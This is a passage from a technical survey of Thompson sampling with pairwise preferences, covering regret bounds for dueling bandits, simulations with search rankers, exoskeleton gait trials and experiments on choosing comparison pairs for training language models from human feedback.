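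The proof uses the likelihood of past preferences to bound the squared Bellman residuals of sampled functions, then uses the Bellman eluder dimension to limit how often those functions can mislead the learner. Feng and Fu report a Bayesian regret of order √T, multiplied by factors that depend on the number of steps, this dimension and the size of the function class. For an infinite class, they measure size by the number of pairs of upper and lower functions needed to enclose every member. The logarithm of this number is about d for linear functions with d features.

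They also find that the two episodes need not come from two fresh draws, and that comparing a new policy with an older one balances exploration and exploitation. The older policy need not add much regret. If it is always the new policy from the previous round, each policy counts about twice, so the total regret is about double that of the new policies alone.

Feng and Fu describe the algorithm as model-free, but the likelihood contains the true transition probabilities. For unknown transitions, they suggest using observed frequencies and put the error at order 1/√t after t episodes. The error would shrink at that rate only if the learner kept visiting every state-action pair, which a learner with low regret avoids. Even if the rate held, errors of 1/√t would add up to order √T, the same order as the main bound.

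### The constant κ

A duel reveals utilities only through the link function, and the link is nearly flat when one arm is far better. If the slope at some utility gap is s, an error of 0.001 in the estimated win probability corresponds to an error of about 0.001/s in the estimated gap. Proofs often cover the worst case by using the smallest slope that can occur, and κ is its inverse. For the logistic link and a largest possible gap of D,

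κ = 2 + e^D + e^(−D).

This is 4 when D is zero, 9.5 when D is 2, 150 when D is 5 and about 22,000 when D is 10.

The constant κ appears in all three results. The kernel algorithm uses it to calculate uncertainty. If the difference between two arms has variance 0.2 and λ = 1, one duel between them reduces the variance to 0.190 when κ is 4, but only to 0.1997 when κ is 150, even if the two arms are in fact equal. In the proof, √κ enters once through β and again through the sum of the uncertainties, so the regret bound grows roughly in proportion to κ. In Feel-Good sampling, vectors of length R allow gaps of up to 2R, so the factor e^R is about √κ.

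Feng and Fu's bound is polynomial in κ. They give κ = 2 for the logistic link, but by their own definition κ is at least 4, because the link's slope never exceeds 1/4. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the totals of two 20-step episodes can differ by up to 20. At that gap κ is about 485 million.

Lopsided duels give little information about the size of a gap. A thousand duels at a gap of 5 determine it about as precisely as 27 duels determine a gap near zero. But a learner rarely needs to know exactly how bad a bad arm is. For example, converting the K/4 bound to utility at a gap of 5 takes a factor of 10 instead of 150.

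For many arms, a proof can avoid most of the cost by giving each duel its own slope instead of the smallest one. Suppose the learner has confidence bounds of this kind, whose width doesn't depend on κ. The regret is then at most of order

d·√(Σ 1/s_t),

up to logarithms, where s_t is the slope at the true gap in round t. The inverse slope is 4 for equal arms and rises to κ at a gap of D. Since it is a convex function of the gap, it is at most 4 + (κ/D)·gap. The gap between two arms cannot exceed the sum of their shortfalls, which is twice the regret of the round. The sum under the root is therefore at most

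4T + (2κ/D)·(total regret).

Solving for the total regret gives a main term of order d√T, which does not depend on κ, plus a term of order d²·κ/D that grows only logarithmically with T. Playing many lopsided duels incurs high regret, so a learner with low regret mostly plays duels where the link is steep. The second term can still be larger than the main term for many rounds. With d = 5 and D = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is 750, and d√T takes about 22,500 rounds to reach that value.

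### Starting from existing preferences

Often some comparisons exist before the learner makes its first choice. Thompson sampling can use them without any change to the algorithm. The learner updates its prior on the old comparisons and starts from the resulting posterior. It doesn't matter how someone chose the old pairs, as long as the choice depended only on data the learner also has.

For a fixed set of arms with a Condorcet winner, the old comparisons lower the information-theoretic bound by reducing the entropy of the best arm. For example, with 10,000 rounds and ten arms that are equally likely to be best at first, the bound is 240. It falls to 117 if the old data give one arm a 90% chance of being best and leave the other nine equally likely. Old data that only rank weak arms against each other may hardly reduce the bound.

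The people who gave the old preferences may be less reliable than those who judge the new duels. A simple model multiplies utility differences by a reliability ρ, so that a rater prefers a to b with probability σ(ρ·(u(a) − u(b))). At ρ = 0 the answers are random, so they don't change the posterior.

Getting ρ wrong is more dangerous for duels than for numerical rewards. Suppose one of two arms is better by one unit, and a careless rater with ρ = 0.2 has compared them 100 times. The rater prefers the better arm about 55 times, a lead of ten wins. With the correct ρ, this lead gives log-odds of 2 that the arm is better, or about 7 to 1. A learner that assumes ρ is 1 gets log-odds of 10, or about 22,000 to 1. Double posterior sampling then compares the two arms about once in 11,000 rounds instead of once in five.

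Even with the correct odds of 7 to 1, the leading arm has a 12% chance of being the worse one. With numerical rewards, lower payoffs than expected would reveal the mistake, but duels between that arm and itself cannot. It is safer to treat ρ as another unknown with its own prior. The old comparisons alone can reveal only the product of ρ and the utilities, so the learner needs some new duels to separate the two.

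### When the objective itself provides exploration

All the algorithms so far try to settle on a best option. In training language models, designers often choose an objective that also penalises departures from a reference policy π₀, usually the model before preference training. Li and colleagues mention a 2023 framework by Xiong and co-authors whose regret includes a term of this kind. The learner chooses a probability distribution π over arms to maximise

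E[u(a)] − τ·D(π‖π₀),

where a is a draw from π, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then a lottery,

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a)·e^(u(a)/τ).

If two arms differ by one unit of utility, π₀ is uniform and τ = 1, the best lottery picks the better arm 73% of the time.

A greedy learner estimates the utilities, computes the lottery π̂ that would be best if the estimates were exact, and draws both arms of the next duel from it. She uses no posterior draws and no bonus. Under this objective, her shortfall is exactly τ·D(π̂‖π*). Let e(a) be the error in the estimated utility of arm a. When the errors are small, the shortfall is approximately

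(1/4τ)·E[(e(a) − e(b))²],

where a and b are two independent draws from π̂. These are the two arms in the duel, so the shortfall depends on exactly the difference that the duel measures, and it depends on the square of the error. In the two-arm example, an estimated gap of 1.2 instead of 1 gives a shortfall of 0.0037. An estimate of 1.1 gives 0.00095, about a quarter as much.

If errors shrink like 1/√t, their squares shrink like 1/t and add up to order log T. The confidence widths of the kernel analysis give a full bound. For d features, it is of order κ²·d²·(log T)²/τ, multiplied by at most e^(2D/τ), if no true or estimated gap exceeds D. The regret of greedy sampling therefore grows much more slowly here than the √T of the earlier bounds.

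In the example, the learner plays the worse arm 27% of the time forever. This adds 0.27 units of utility per round to ordinary regret but nothing to regret under the new objective, because the best lottery plays the worse arm equally often. The penalty also makes the learner keep exploring, because two draws from the lottery differ, and so produce an informative duel, in 39% of rounds no matter how much the learner already knows. Under double posterior sampling, such duels become rare.

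How much the learner explores depends on τ. Suppose τ is 0.1 and early results give the worse arm an estimated lead of one unit. The greedy lottery then picks the better arm with probability 0.0045%, and the two arms are compared about once in 11,000 rounds. The factor e^(2D/τ) in the bound is e^20, which makes the bound too large to be useful in practice. As τ approaches zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one, and the learner again needs something like a posterior draw to make her try an arm that looks worse.

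## Simulations and trials with human subjects

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true preferences, so she can calculate an algorithm's regret exactly and repeat the run hundreds of times. In a trial with people, nobody knows the true preferences, and every comparison takes a participant's time. Researchers have therefore tested Thompson sampling with pairwise preferences mostly in simulations, with only a few small human trials.

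### Choosing between search rankers

Many of the simulations concern web search, where each arm is a ranker, a function that orders documents for a query. A search engine can compare two rankers by mixing their results into a single list and recording which ranker's results the user clicks. Wu and Liu tested D-TS on preference matrices that other researchers had derived for rankers in a Microsoft dataset. Each simulated duel is a random draw with the win probability given in the matrix.

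One test used five rankers, the best of which beats the runner-up 53.5% of the time and the other three between 61% and 77% of the time. Over 500 runs, D-TS had much lower regret than all nine rivals, including RMED1, whose long-run regret matches the theoretical minimum on many preference matrices. The regret of the two algorithms eventually grew at a similar rate, as the lower bound suggests, but D-TS reached that rate sooner. Wu and Liu explain that misleading early results can keep RMED1 on poor arms for a long time, while D-TS, which samples from a posterior, always has some chance of trying the best arm.

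A second set of five rankers has no Condorcet winner. Three rankers form a cycle, and no matchup is more lopsided than 54–46. Plain D-TS had higher regret than ECW-RMED, the fast algorithm for Copeland winners, because it kept switching between the three Copeland winners. D-TS+, which breaks ties by estimated regret, did better than ECW-RMED and had less than a tenth of the regret of CCB, an upper-confidence-bound method. The regret of D-TS+ also varied less. After a million rounds, its standard deviation was 13% of the mean, compared with almost twice the mean for ECW-RMED.

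Wu and Liu repeated the comparison on other matrices, including some derived from a survey of sushi preferences and from arXiv's search engine. They used 100 runs for matrices of 10 to 100 arms and only 10 runs for a 500-arm matrix. Among the problems with a Condorcet winner, D-TS lost on only one, a five-arm matrix in which arm 1 beats every rival 55% of the time and arm 2 beats the remaining arms 95% of the time. SAVAGE, an older algorithm that explores first and then commits, did best there. Arm 2 beats arms 3 to 5 so often that SAVAGE can quickly rule them out as the Condorcet winner.

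D-TS also beat RMED1 on the four-arm cyclic matrix for which RMED1's long-run regret is about nine times the minimum. Wu and Liu did not test RMED2FH, the version of RMED designed for such cases, so this result does not show that D-TS is close to optimal on this matrix.

Some simulations also delayed the results, since a search engine may process clicks in batches. The delay worsened ECW-RMED's performance much more than D-TS's. On a nine-arm matrix where ECW-RMED normally has lower regret, D-TS did better once each batch covered more than about 300 rounds, probably because D-TS keeps varying its duels with fresh posterior draws while it waits for results.

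### Sampling without confidence bounds

Wu and Liu also ran D-TS without its confidence bounds, to test whether the bounds matter as much in practice as in the proof. As the theory predicts, this version had higher regret than D-TS on the five-arm matrix where SAVAGE did best, and it never settled on playing the Copeland winner against itself in a problem where that winner loses to another arm.

The bounds seemed to matter much less on the two sets of five web-search rankers, and Wu and Liu suggest that dropping the bounds may even help in such cases. They also note that a Condorcet winner needs no protection from stronger challengers because it beats every other option.

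### Hundreds of rankers

With 700 rankers, D-TS has to draw win probabilities for 244,650 pairs in every round. *MergeDTS* (Li, Markov and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for problems of this size. The algorithm splits the rankers into small batches and runs duels only within a batch. It drops a ranker once the confidence bounds show that another ranker in its batch beats it, and it merges batches as they shrink. It uses posterior draws to choose both rankers in a duel, but unlike D-TS, it picks an opponent that the first ranker is likely to beat. This avoids long series of duels between almost equal rankers.

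The tests ran for 100 million rounds, which is about 1% of a large search engine's weekly traffic. The table gives the average running time in days.

| Algorithm | 136 rankers | 700 rankers |
|---|---|---|
| MergeDTS | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| MergeRUCB | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| REX3 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Self-Sparring | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| RMED1 | 0.36 | 18 (estimated) |
| D-TS | 5.23 | 100 (estimated) |

MergeRUCB is an earlier batch method that picks the first ranker of each duel at random. Its average regret over 50 runs was almost twice that of MergeDTS. MergeDTS also beat D-TS and Self-Sparring on the sets of 136 and 220 rankers, although those two methods had lower regret in the early rounds. With 700 rankers, MergeDTS had slightly higher total regret than Self-Sparring, but it had found the best ranker after three million rounds, while Self-Sparring's regret was still growing after 100 million.

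Self-Sparring keeps a single success rate for each arm, so it can perform poorly when the best arm's average is barely higher than the others'. Li, Markov and colleagues tested this on 20 arms, where the best arm beats each of the others 51% of the time and the other 19 form a circle in which each always beats nine and always loses to nine. The best arm's average chance of winning is therefore 0.51, and every other arm's is just under 0.50. Over 100 runs of ten million rounds, Self-Sparring's regret was about ten times that of MergeDTS. Self-Sparring did well in an easier circle, where the best arm wins 60% of its duels and duels between the others are split 51–49. Like the first circle, this one lacks the total order that the argument for Self-Sparring assumes, so that condition is stricter than the algorithm needs.

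MergeDTS's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover these results, because it requires the exploration parameter α to exceed 0.5 and the tests used 0.26. Lowering α from 1 to 0.41 cut regret by about two-thirds, because MergeDTS then eliminates rankers on less evidence. At still lower values it sometimes eliminated the best ranker, after which regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This happened in 1 of 100 runs at α = 0.21, in 4 at 0.17 and in 10 at 0.13. It didn't happen in 100 runs at 0.26, but that is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Li, Markov and colleagues tuned α on one of the nine large test problems, and tuned D-TS and MergeRUCB on the same one.

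MergeDTS also had the lowest regret on 32 rankers with two Copeland winners and no Condorcet winner, a case its theorem doesn't cover. In 99 of 100 runs it eliminated one of the two winners, and in the remaining run it eliminated both.

Simulated users generated the preferences in these tests by clicking on results according to their relevance, with three levels of noise. Each "ranker" was a single feature, such as a standard word-matching score, rather than a complete search engine. Still, these matrices are a harder test than most of the simulations below because they were not designed to fit a utility model and the preferences between rankers contain cycles.

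### Comparing whole episodes

Novoseller and colleagues tested Dueling Posterior Sampling in three environments, with 100 runs of each algorithm:

- RiverSwim has six states and two actions. One action leads to a small reward that is easy to find. The other, repeated many times, can reach a distant goal with a much larger reward.
- The random decision problems have ten states and five actions, and most of their rewards are small.
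- In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The learner sees its position and speed on a ten-by-ten grid, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps.

A program generated the preferences by comparing the total rewards of two episodes, with five levels of noise. The preference-based baseline was Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), which explores by sometimes acting at random. Dueling Posterior Sampling did significantly better than EPMC in all three environments. Tuning doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers tuned EPMC separately for every noise level and their own algorithm only for the least noisy one. They plotted the results as curves and gave no numerical margin.

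They also varied how the learner turns preferences into rewards. The version with a proof uses Bayesian linear regression, but versions with Gaussian processes, which lack a complete proof, often did best. The linear version worked well with logistic preferences, although its theorem assumes a linear link.

In RiverSwim, most versions did best at the second-lowest noise level rather than the lowest. An episode whose total reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time at the second-lowest level and practically always at the lowest. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly noise-free preferences make it harder to escape from the small reward.

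A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe policy always earns 1, and a risky one earns 10 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky policy earns more on average (3.3 against 1), but it loses two comparisons in three if the better episode always wins. At the second-lowest noise level it wins 51%, because its successes still win almost every time and its failures, which fall short by only 1, sometimes win by chance. With noise, how often a policy wins depends on the size of the difference in reward as well as its direction. A learner with a good model of the rewards could correct for this, but it would need enough successful episodes to do so.

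### Arms with known features

Li and colleagues adapted Feel-Good Thompson Sampling to duels and tested it on synthetic data with 32 arms and 2,500 rounds. Each arm had 5, 10 or 15 features, all either +1 or −1. The true weights were a random unit vector, and preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model that the algorithm assumes. The algorithm's regret was well below that of three upper-confidence-bound methods at every number of features, although Li and colleagues call the methods comparable in their conclusion. They report 10 runs in one place and 30 in another.

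The problem with five features is easier than it looks because the 32 arms cover all 32 combinations of five signs. The best arm is the one whose signs match those of the weights.

The algorithm also performed well without the Feel-Good bonus, which surprised Li and colleagues. But the simulation drew the weights at random, so it measured average regret, for which double posterior sampling needs no bonus. Testing whether the bonus is useful would require weights chosen to make ordinary sampling fail. The experiment also counted each result fully in the posterior, four times as heavily as in the theorem, so the published guarantee doesn't cover it.

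Lazzaro and colleagues compared their kernel-based Thompson sampling method with POP-BO, MaxMinLCB and MR-LPF on the one-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test curve with many local peaks, in 30 runs of 300 rounds each. Thompson sampling had significantly lower total regret than POP-BO and MR-LPF, and about the same as MaxMinLCB. By the last round, it was choosing better arms than MaxMinLCB.

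MR-LPF has the best theoretical rate of the four, but at 300 rounds its advantage over Thompson sampling is only a factor of 1.6, which constant factors can easily outweigh. Its final choices were competitive with those of the other methods, but its total regret was higher because it explores in batches and cannot adjust until a batch ends.

The second test used 63 mixtures of silver, gold and zinc from OCx24, a dataset that records how much hydrogen various catalysts produce. It had 800 rounds and 30 runs. Thompson sampling was making the best choices of the four preference methods by the end. Its total regret was again well below that of POP-BO and MR-LPF and close to that of MaxMinLCB. The yields were measured, but a program generated the preferences from them using the assumed link. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that chemists could rank two catalysts from early signs, such as the initial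 reaction rate, without waiting for a full measurement. The simulation doesn't test whether chemists would rank catalysts correctly this way. A laboratory could also measure all 63 mixtures once with far fewer than 800 experiments.

Every preference in the tests of Dueling Posterior Sampling, Feel-Good sampling and the kernel method came from a hidden utility function, so the tests do not show how these methods perform when preferences form a cycle or some raters are careless.

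### Preferences compared with true rewards

Two of these studies also ran a Thompson sampler that receives numerical rewards. In the catalyst and Ackley tests, the numerical version had much lower regret than the preference-based version after the same number of rounds.

A rough calculation shows how much information is lost when a preference replaces a direct measurement. Suppose the learner already knows the value of the leading arm and wants to know how far behind a new arm is. If each measurement has a noise variance of 1, n measurements of the new arm estimate the gap with a variance of 1/n. With a logistic link and two nearly equal arms, n duels give a variance of about 4/n, so it takes about four duels to match one measurement, and more when the gap is large.

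A comparison may cost less than a measurement. Lazzaro and colleagues gave the preference-based and numerical methods the same budget on the catalyst data, up to the price of 800 comparisons, and let a measurement cost 1, 3, 5 or 7 times as much as a comparison. At a ratio of 7, that budget covers only 114 measurements. The preference-based method did better once measurements were expensive enough.

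The gap was smaller in reinforcement learning. Novoseller and colleagues compared their algorithm with ordinary posterior sampling, which receives the true reward of every step, up to 50 numbers per episode in RiverSwim. Their algorithm receives only one preference for each pair of episodes, yet it was competitive. One reason may be that RiverSwim has only 12 combinations of state and action, so the algorithm has to estimate only 12 rewards, and both algorithms observe all the movements between states directly. The result may not carry over to environments with thousands of states.

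### Walking in an exoskeleton

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2020) moved posterior sampling from simulation to human trials in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. Their subjects walked in Atalante, a motorised lower-body exoskeleton, and said which gaits they found more comfortable.

The algorithm, CoSpar, models the walker's utilities with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar gaits have similar utilities. It draws a utility function from the posterior and has the walker try the gait with the highest utility under that draw. The walker then compares this gait with an earlier one and can also suggest an improvement, such as a longer step, which the algorithm treats as another preference.

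Three able-bodied subjects used CoSpar to find a comfortable step length. The algorithm arrived at similar but not identical step lengths across subjects. After 20 trials, each subject ranked three gaits without being told which was which, to check the utilities the algorithm had learned. This is a sensible check but a weak one for any single subject, because a random guess would put three gaits in the right order one time in six.

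A gait has many features besides step length. Six features with ten values each would give a million gaits, too many to search at once. The follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), introduced LineCoSpar, which in each round considers only the gaits the walker has already tried and those along a random line through the best gait found so far. Six able-bodied subjects used it to adjust six features, including step length, step width and the tilt of the pelvis. Their preferences differed from person to person but were related to objective measures of how dynamic the walking was.

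A later trial, *ROIAL* (2021), varied four gait features with three able-bodied subjects to map each person's preferences over all comfortable gaits. It chose gaits for the information they would provide instead of sampling the best one, so it supports learning from comparisons more than Thompson sampling.

These trials show that people can answer the questions and that the algorithm can find gaits they like within a session. They cannot measure regret, because nobody knows which gait is truly best for a given walker. The proofs assume fixed preferences, but a walker's preferences may change as she tires or gets used to the machine. The proofs are also of little help at this scale. With ten gaits and 20 comparisons, the K/4 bound on regret is 10.7, which is more than the largest possible regret of 10.

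The trials also did not compare Thompson sampling with another method of choosing gaits on the same people. Such a comparison would need more subjects. Suppose each walker tried one gait found by Thompson sampling and one found by another method, without knowing which was which, and 70% of all walkers would prefer the first. A trial would need about 47 walkers to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level.

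## Experiments with language models

Developers of chatbots train them partly on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer uses tens of thousands of such choices to adjust the model. Raters' time is expensive, so it matters which two answers they see. A typical round has three steps:

1. The learner takes a prompt x, and the language model writes N candidate answers to it.
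2. The learner chooses two of the candidates, and a rater picks one.
3. The learner fits a reward model to the choices so far. This is a neural network that gives each answer y a score r(x,y), which plays the part of an arm's utility.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, fitting means minimising the sum over past duels of

−ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

Each prompt brings new arms, so the learner has to generalise across prompts. Reward models do this by reusing most of a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and adding a small network, called a head, to turn those numbers into a score. Even a small head with two hidden layers of 128 units has 16,384 weights between those layers alone, and nobody has a practical way to sample from the exact Bayesian posterior over them.

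### Ensembles in place of a posterior

Experiments with language models usually approximate a posterior draw by picking one head at random from an ensemble. The learner trains all the heads on the same choices, but starts each from different random weights and penalizes it for moving away from them. The heads converge where data are plentiful and keep their initial differences where data are sparse.

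An epistemic neural network generalizes this idea. It takes an extra input z, the epistemic index, and gives a score r(x,y|z). Drawing z at random produces one plausible reward function. In an ensemble, z is the number of the head.

To imitate double posterior sampling, the learner draws a head at random and picks the candidate that head scores highest, then repeats this to pick a second. If both draws give the same answer, the language-model versions usually redraw the second. Suppose nine out of ten heads score answer A highest and one scores B highest. Two independent draws would give different answers in 18% of rounds. With up to 30 redraws, the learner compares A with B in about 96% of rounds. Redrawing would be a poor way to keep regret low, but showing a bad answer does little harm when the reader is a paid rater.

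The approximation is coarse because, with ten heads, every answer's estimated probability of being best is a multiple of 10%. If an answer's true probability of being best is 1%, none of the heads will score it highest about 90% of the time, even if each head is an exact posterior draw.

Ensembles can also be overconfident. For example, if an unknown number has a standard Gaussian prior and is measured 99 times with a noise variance of 1, its posterior standard deviation is 0.1. If each member of an ensemble starts from its own draw from the prior and fits the same 99 measurements, with a squared penalty for moving away from that draw, the standard deviation across members is only 0.01. Adding separate noise to each member's copy of the data would correct this, but the ensemble studies below do not describe this step. Neural networks trained for a limited number of steps may behave differently,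 so the example shows that the error is possible but not how large it would be.

One can partly test an ensemble by having it predict several outcomes together. Suppose half the heads give an answer a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, the same as if every head gave it 50%. But if two raters judge the pair, the divided ensemble predicts an 82% chance that they agree, while the uniform ensemble predicts 50%. A model with a single head cannot represent this difference.

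The regret theorems in the earlier sections do not cover these approximations. Sampling from an ensemble has guarantees in linear bandits with numerical rewards, but they do not extend to neural networks trained on duels.

### Four rules for choosing the pair

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used an ensemble of ten heads to compare rules for choosing pairs. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidates. The four rules were:

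- Passive exploration shows two different answers sampled from the language model and ignores the reward model.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single head and draws two answers with probabilities proportional to e^(r/τ), where a small temperature τ favours high scores.
- Infomax shows the pair whose win probability varies most from head to head.
- Double posterior sampling draws two heads and shows their favourites, with up to 30 redraws.

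Dwaracherla and colleagues call the last rule double Thompson sampling and cite Wu and Liu, but the rule lacks D-TS's separate posteriors for each pair and its elimination steps.

The rater was a program that scored options with a reward model, which the researchers built on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to Anthropic's published human preference datasets. The program converted the difference between two scores into a win probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, then drew the choice at random. When given the same pair twice, it made the same choice 62% of the time on average. If the score difference were the same for every pair, the higher-scoring option would win about 75% of the time.

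To test a learner, the researchers had Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts, then selected the answer to each prompt that the learner's reward model scored highest. The win rate was the simulated rater's average probability of choosing that answer over an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

Over five runs, double posterior sampling reached the highest win rate. It needed only about 3,000 choices to match the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information that did not help find good answers. For example, the heads may disagree strongly about which of two poor answers is worse, but settling this does not help to pick the best of 100.

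Boltzmann exploration did best at low temperatures. It draws both answers from the same kind of distribution as the greedy learner with logarithmic regret under a penalised objective, but that guarantee is weak when the temperature is low. One prompt showed a weakness of Boltzmann exploration. The simulated rater preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time, and both Boltzmann exploration and double posterior sampling at some point ranked the pair the wrong way round. Double posterior sampling recovered because its heads still disagreed about the pair, while Boltzmann exploration had settled on the worse answer. This is a single prompt, chosen as an illustration, but it shows the failure that posterior sampling is supposed to prevent.

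The comparison between rules is fairly well controlled, since all the learners had the same candidates, rater and number of choices, and the researchers tuned each one. The tenfold saving is harder to apply to a real chatbot, because only the heads were trained. Gemini Nano itself never changed, so feedback could not produce an answer better than the best of its 100 attempts. All the win rates levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the reward model's limited capacity.

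### Live users and paid raters

A company may ask its customers to compare two answers, or pay raters to do so. Customers use the answers they see, so the learner should keep regret low. With paid raters, only the quality of the final model matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that the two cases need different rules, and that Dwaracherla and colleagues used a rule suited to the first case but measured success by the standard of the second.

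SEA chooses the first answer by posterior sampling, whether the feedback comes from live users or paid raters. For live users, it chooses the second answer by sampling again until the two answers differ. For paid raters, it chooses the answer whose chance of beating the first varies most across the ensemble. Each duel shown to paid raters therefore includes one strong answer and an opponent chosen for the information it provides.

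SEA also trains the language model as choices arrive, so the candidates improve. Most of the experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model to make the winner of each pair more likely and the loser less likely. The ensemble of 20 heads selects each pair from 20 candidates. After the first 1,000 samples, a randomly drawn head also supplies about 30% of the training labels in place of the rater.

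The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with a budget of 50,000 choices and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Over three runs of each experiment, SEA had higher win rates than passive online training at every model size. With DPO, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many choices as passive training to reach the same win rates. Two other methods of active exploration were less consistent. One of them, APL, learned much faster than passive training with the smallest model but had almost no advantage with the largest.

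SEA's gain comes partly from choosing pairs and partly from training on the ensemble's labels. When Liu and colleagues trained the smallest model without those labels, SEA still beat passive training but did worse than the full method. A version that learned only a reward model, as in the 2024 study with Gemini Nano, stopped improving once the ensemble had converged.

Liu and colleagues also compared three rules for the pair directly, again with the smallest model:

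| Rule | Quality of answers shown during training | Quality of the final model for a given budget |
|---|---|---|
| Two posterior draws | Best | Worst |
| One draw and its most informative opponent | Middle | Best |
| Most uncertain pair | Worst | Middle |

The order in the last column conflicts with Dwaracherla and colleagues' result, in which choosing the pair by two posterior draws beat choosing the most uncertain pair by a wide margin. At least two differences in design could explain the conflict. First, Liu and colleagues trained the language model on the pairs themselves, and two similar answers are of little use for training with DPO because raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other largely cancel out. Second, their main rater always chose the answer with the higher score, so a single comparison settled even a close duel, whereas the Bradley–Terry rater answers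 close duels almost at random.

### Pairs as training data

More recent work supports the view that good duels do not necessarily make good training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests several rules for building preference datasets for training reward models and language models. Double Thompson sampling found high-quality answers, but its datasets gave worse results than randomly chosen pairs. Datasets from MaxMinLCB, the confidence-bound method that performed about as well as Thompson sampling on the catalyst data, also did worse than random pairs. Both rules tend to pair one good answer with another, which gave the models too little contrast to learn from. Two rules that favour pairs with a large difference in quality did much better.

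*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends a nearly opposite rule, which selects answers with almost equal rewards for comparison on the grounds that these are the most ambiguous. The paper reports better reward models than existing methods produce.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives some support to both ideas. Close duels are better for measuring a gap in reward, because the logistic curve is steepest near a gap of zero. But the worse answer wins 45% of the time at a gap of 0.2, compared with 12% at a gap of 2, so a method that trains directly on winners and losers will often push the language model the wrong way when duels are close. The formula does not show which effect is larger for a given training method, and the two papers disagree even about reward models.

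How pairs are chosen may also matter less when the language model is already good. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random pairs in online DPO, at equal budgets, with a two-stage rule that selects prompts on which the language model is uncertain and then filters pairs by their reward margin. The rule did not easily beat random choice. A strong model's own samples may already be varied and relevant enough to learn from. Because the rule does not draw from a posterior, the result is a reason for caution about active selection in general, but it does not test Thompson sampling.

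### Twenty thousand choices instead of 200,000

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction so far in the amount of feedback needed. The Google DeepMind team, which includes several researchers from the Gemini Nano study, trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that ordinary offline training reached with 200,000.

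They compared four methods, which differ in when the models learn and how the learner selects pairs:

- Offline training collects all the choices using answers from the initial model, then fits the reward model, then trains the language model.
- Periodic training repeats this process every 25,600 choices, with new answers from the latest language model.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 choices. For each prompt it samples 16 answers and shows the rater two of them at random.
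- Information-directed exploration works like online training but uses an ensemble to choose the two answers.

The ensemble has 100 members. Each is the sum of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that is trained. The fixed network acts like a draw from the prior, because the trained one corrects it only where there are data. These networks and a separate head for the best single estimate add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

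For each prompt, the learner computes every member's win probability for each of the 120 possible pairs and shows the rater the pair with the largest variance across members. The variance is zero if all the members give a pair a 50% chance, and 0.16 if half give it 90% and half give it 10%. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected information about which member is right, in nats, is at least twice the variance. In the second case, that bound is 0.32 and the exact value is 0.37.

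One of the paper's example prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two would reveal almost nothing about which answer is correct.

This rule is essentially infomax, which performed worse than double posterior sampling in the Gemini Nano study. It considers only information, so despite its name it differs from information-directed sampling, which divides squared regret by information. The new paper does not test double posterior sampling, so it does not show that infomax is now better. Infomax may suit the new setting better than the old one, because the language model now improves during training and its 16 candidates improve with it, leaving fewer chances to waste a choice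 on two bad answers. But the 2026 study also uses a larger ensemble, fewer candidates and a reward model that learns throughout its layers, and only a direct comparison could show what difference these changes make.

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The tenfold figure compares the complete method with offline training, so it includes the benefit of online updates. In offline training, every choice is between answers from the initial model, so the choices become less informative about the language model's current answers as it improves.

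Online training had a problem of its own. In earlier methods the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge. For an answer Y that the learner compares with Y′, the training signal is

p(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where p is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number. A positive signal makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If p is 0.7, the signals for the two answers are +0.20 and −0.20 without the nudge. With ε = 0.01 they are +0.21 and −0.19, so the training favours both answers slightly over anything the model did not write. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model also avoided the collapse, but at the price of a lower win rate.

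The online method also includes the nudge, so the gap between its curve and that of information-directed exploration best measures what choosing the pairs contributes. A different type of head cannot explain the gap, since the researchers found that it did not help the other methods. The paper plots an improvement and calls the gains from both online learning and exploration enormous, but it gives no separate multiple for exploration. One cannot credit the whole factor of ten to the choice of pairs, let alone to Thompson sampling. The paper also deliberately omits details needed to reproduce the results.

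### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices with their method would match a billion with offline training. Nobody has run either experiment. The study had 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each, so the offline projection assumes 5,000 times as many choices as the study had.

They fitted each win rate after n choices with a curve of the form

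w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b),

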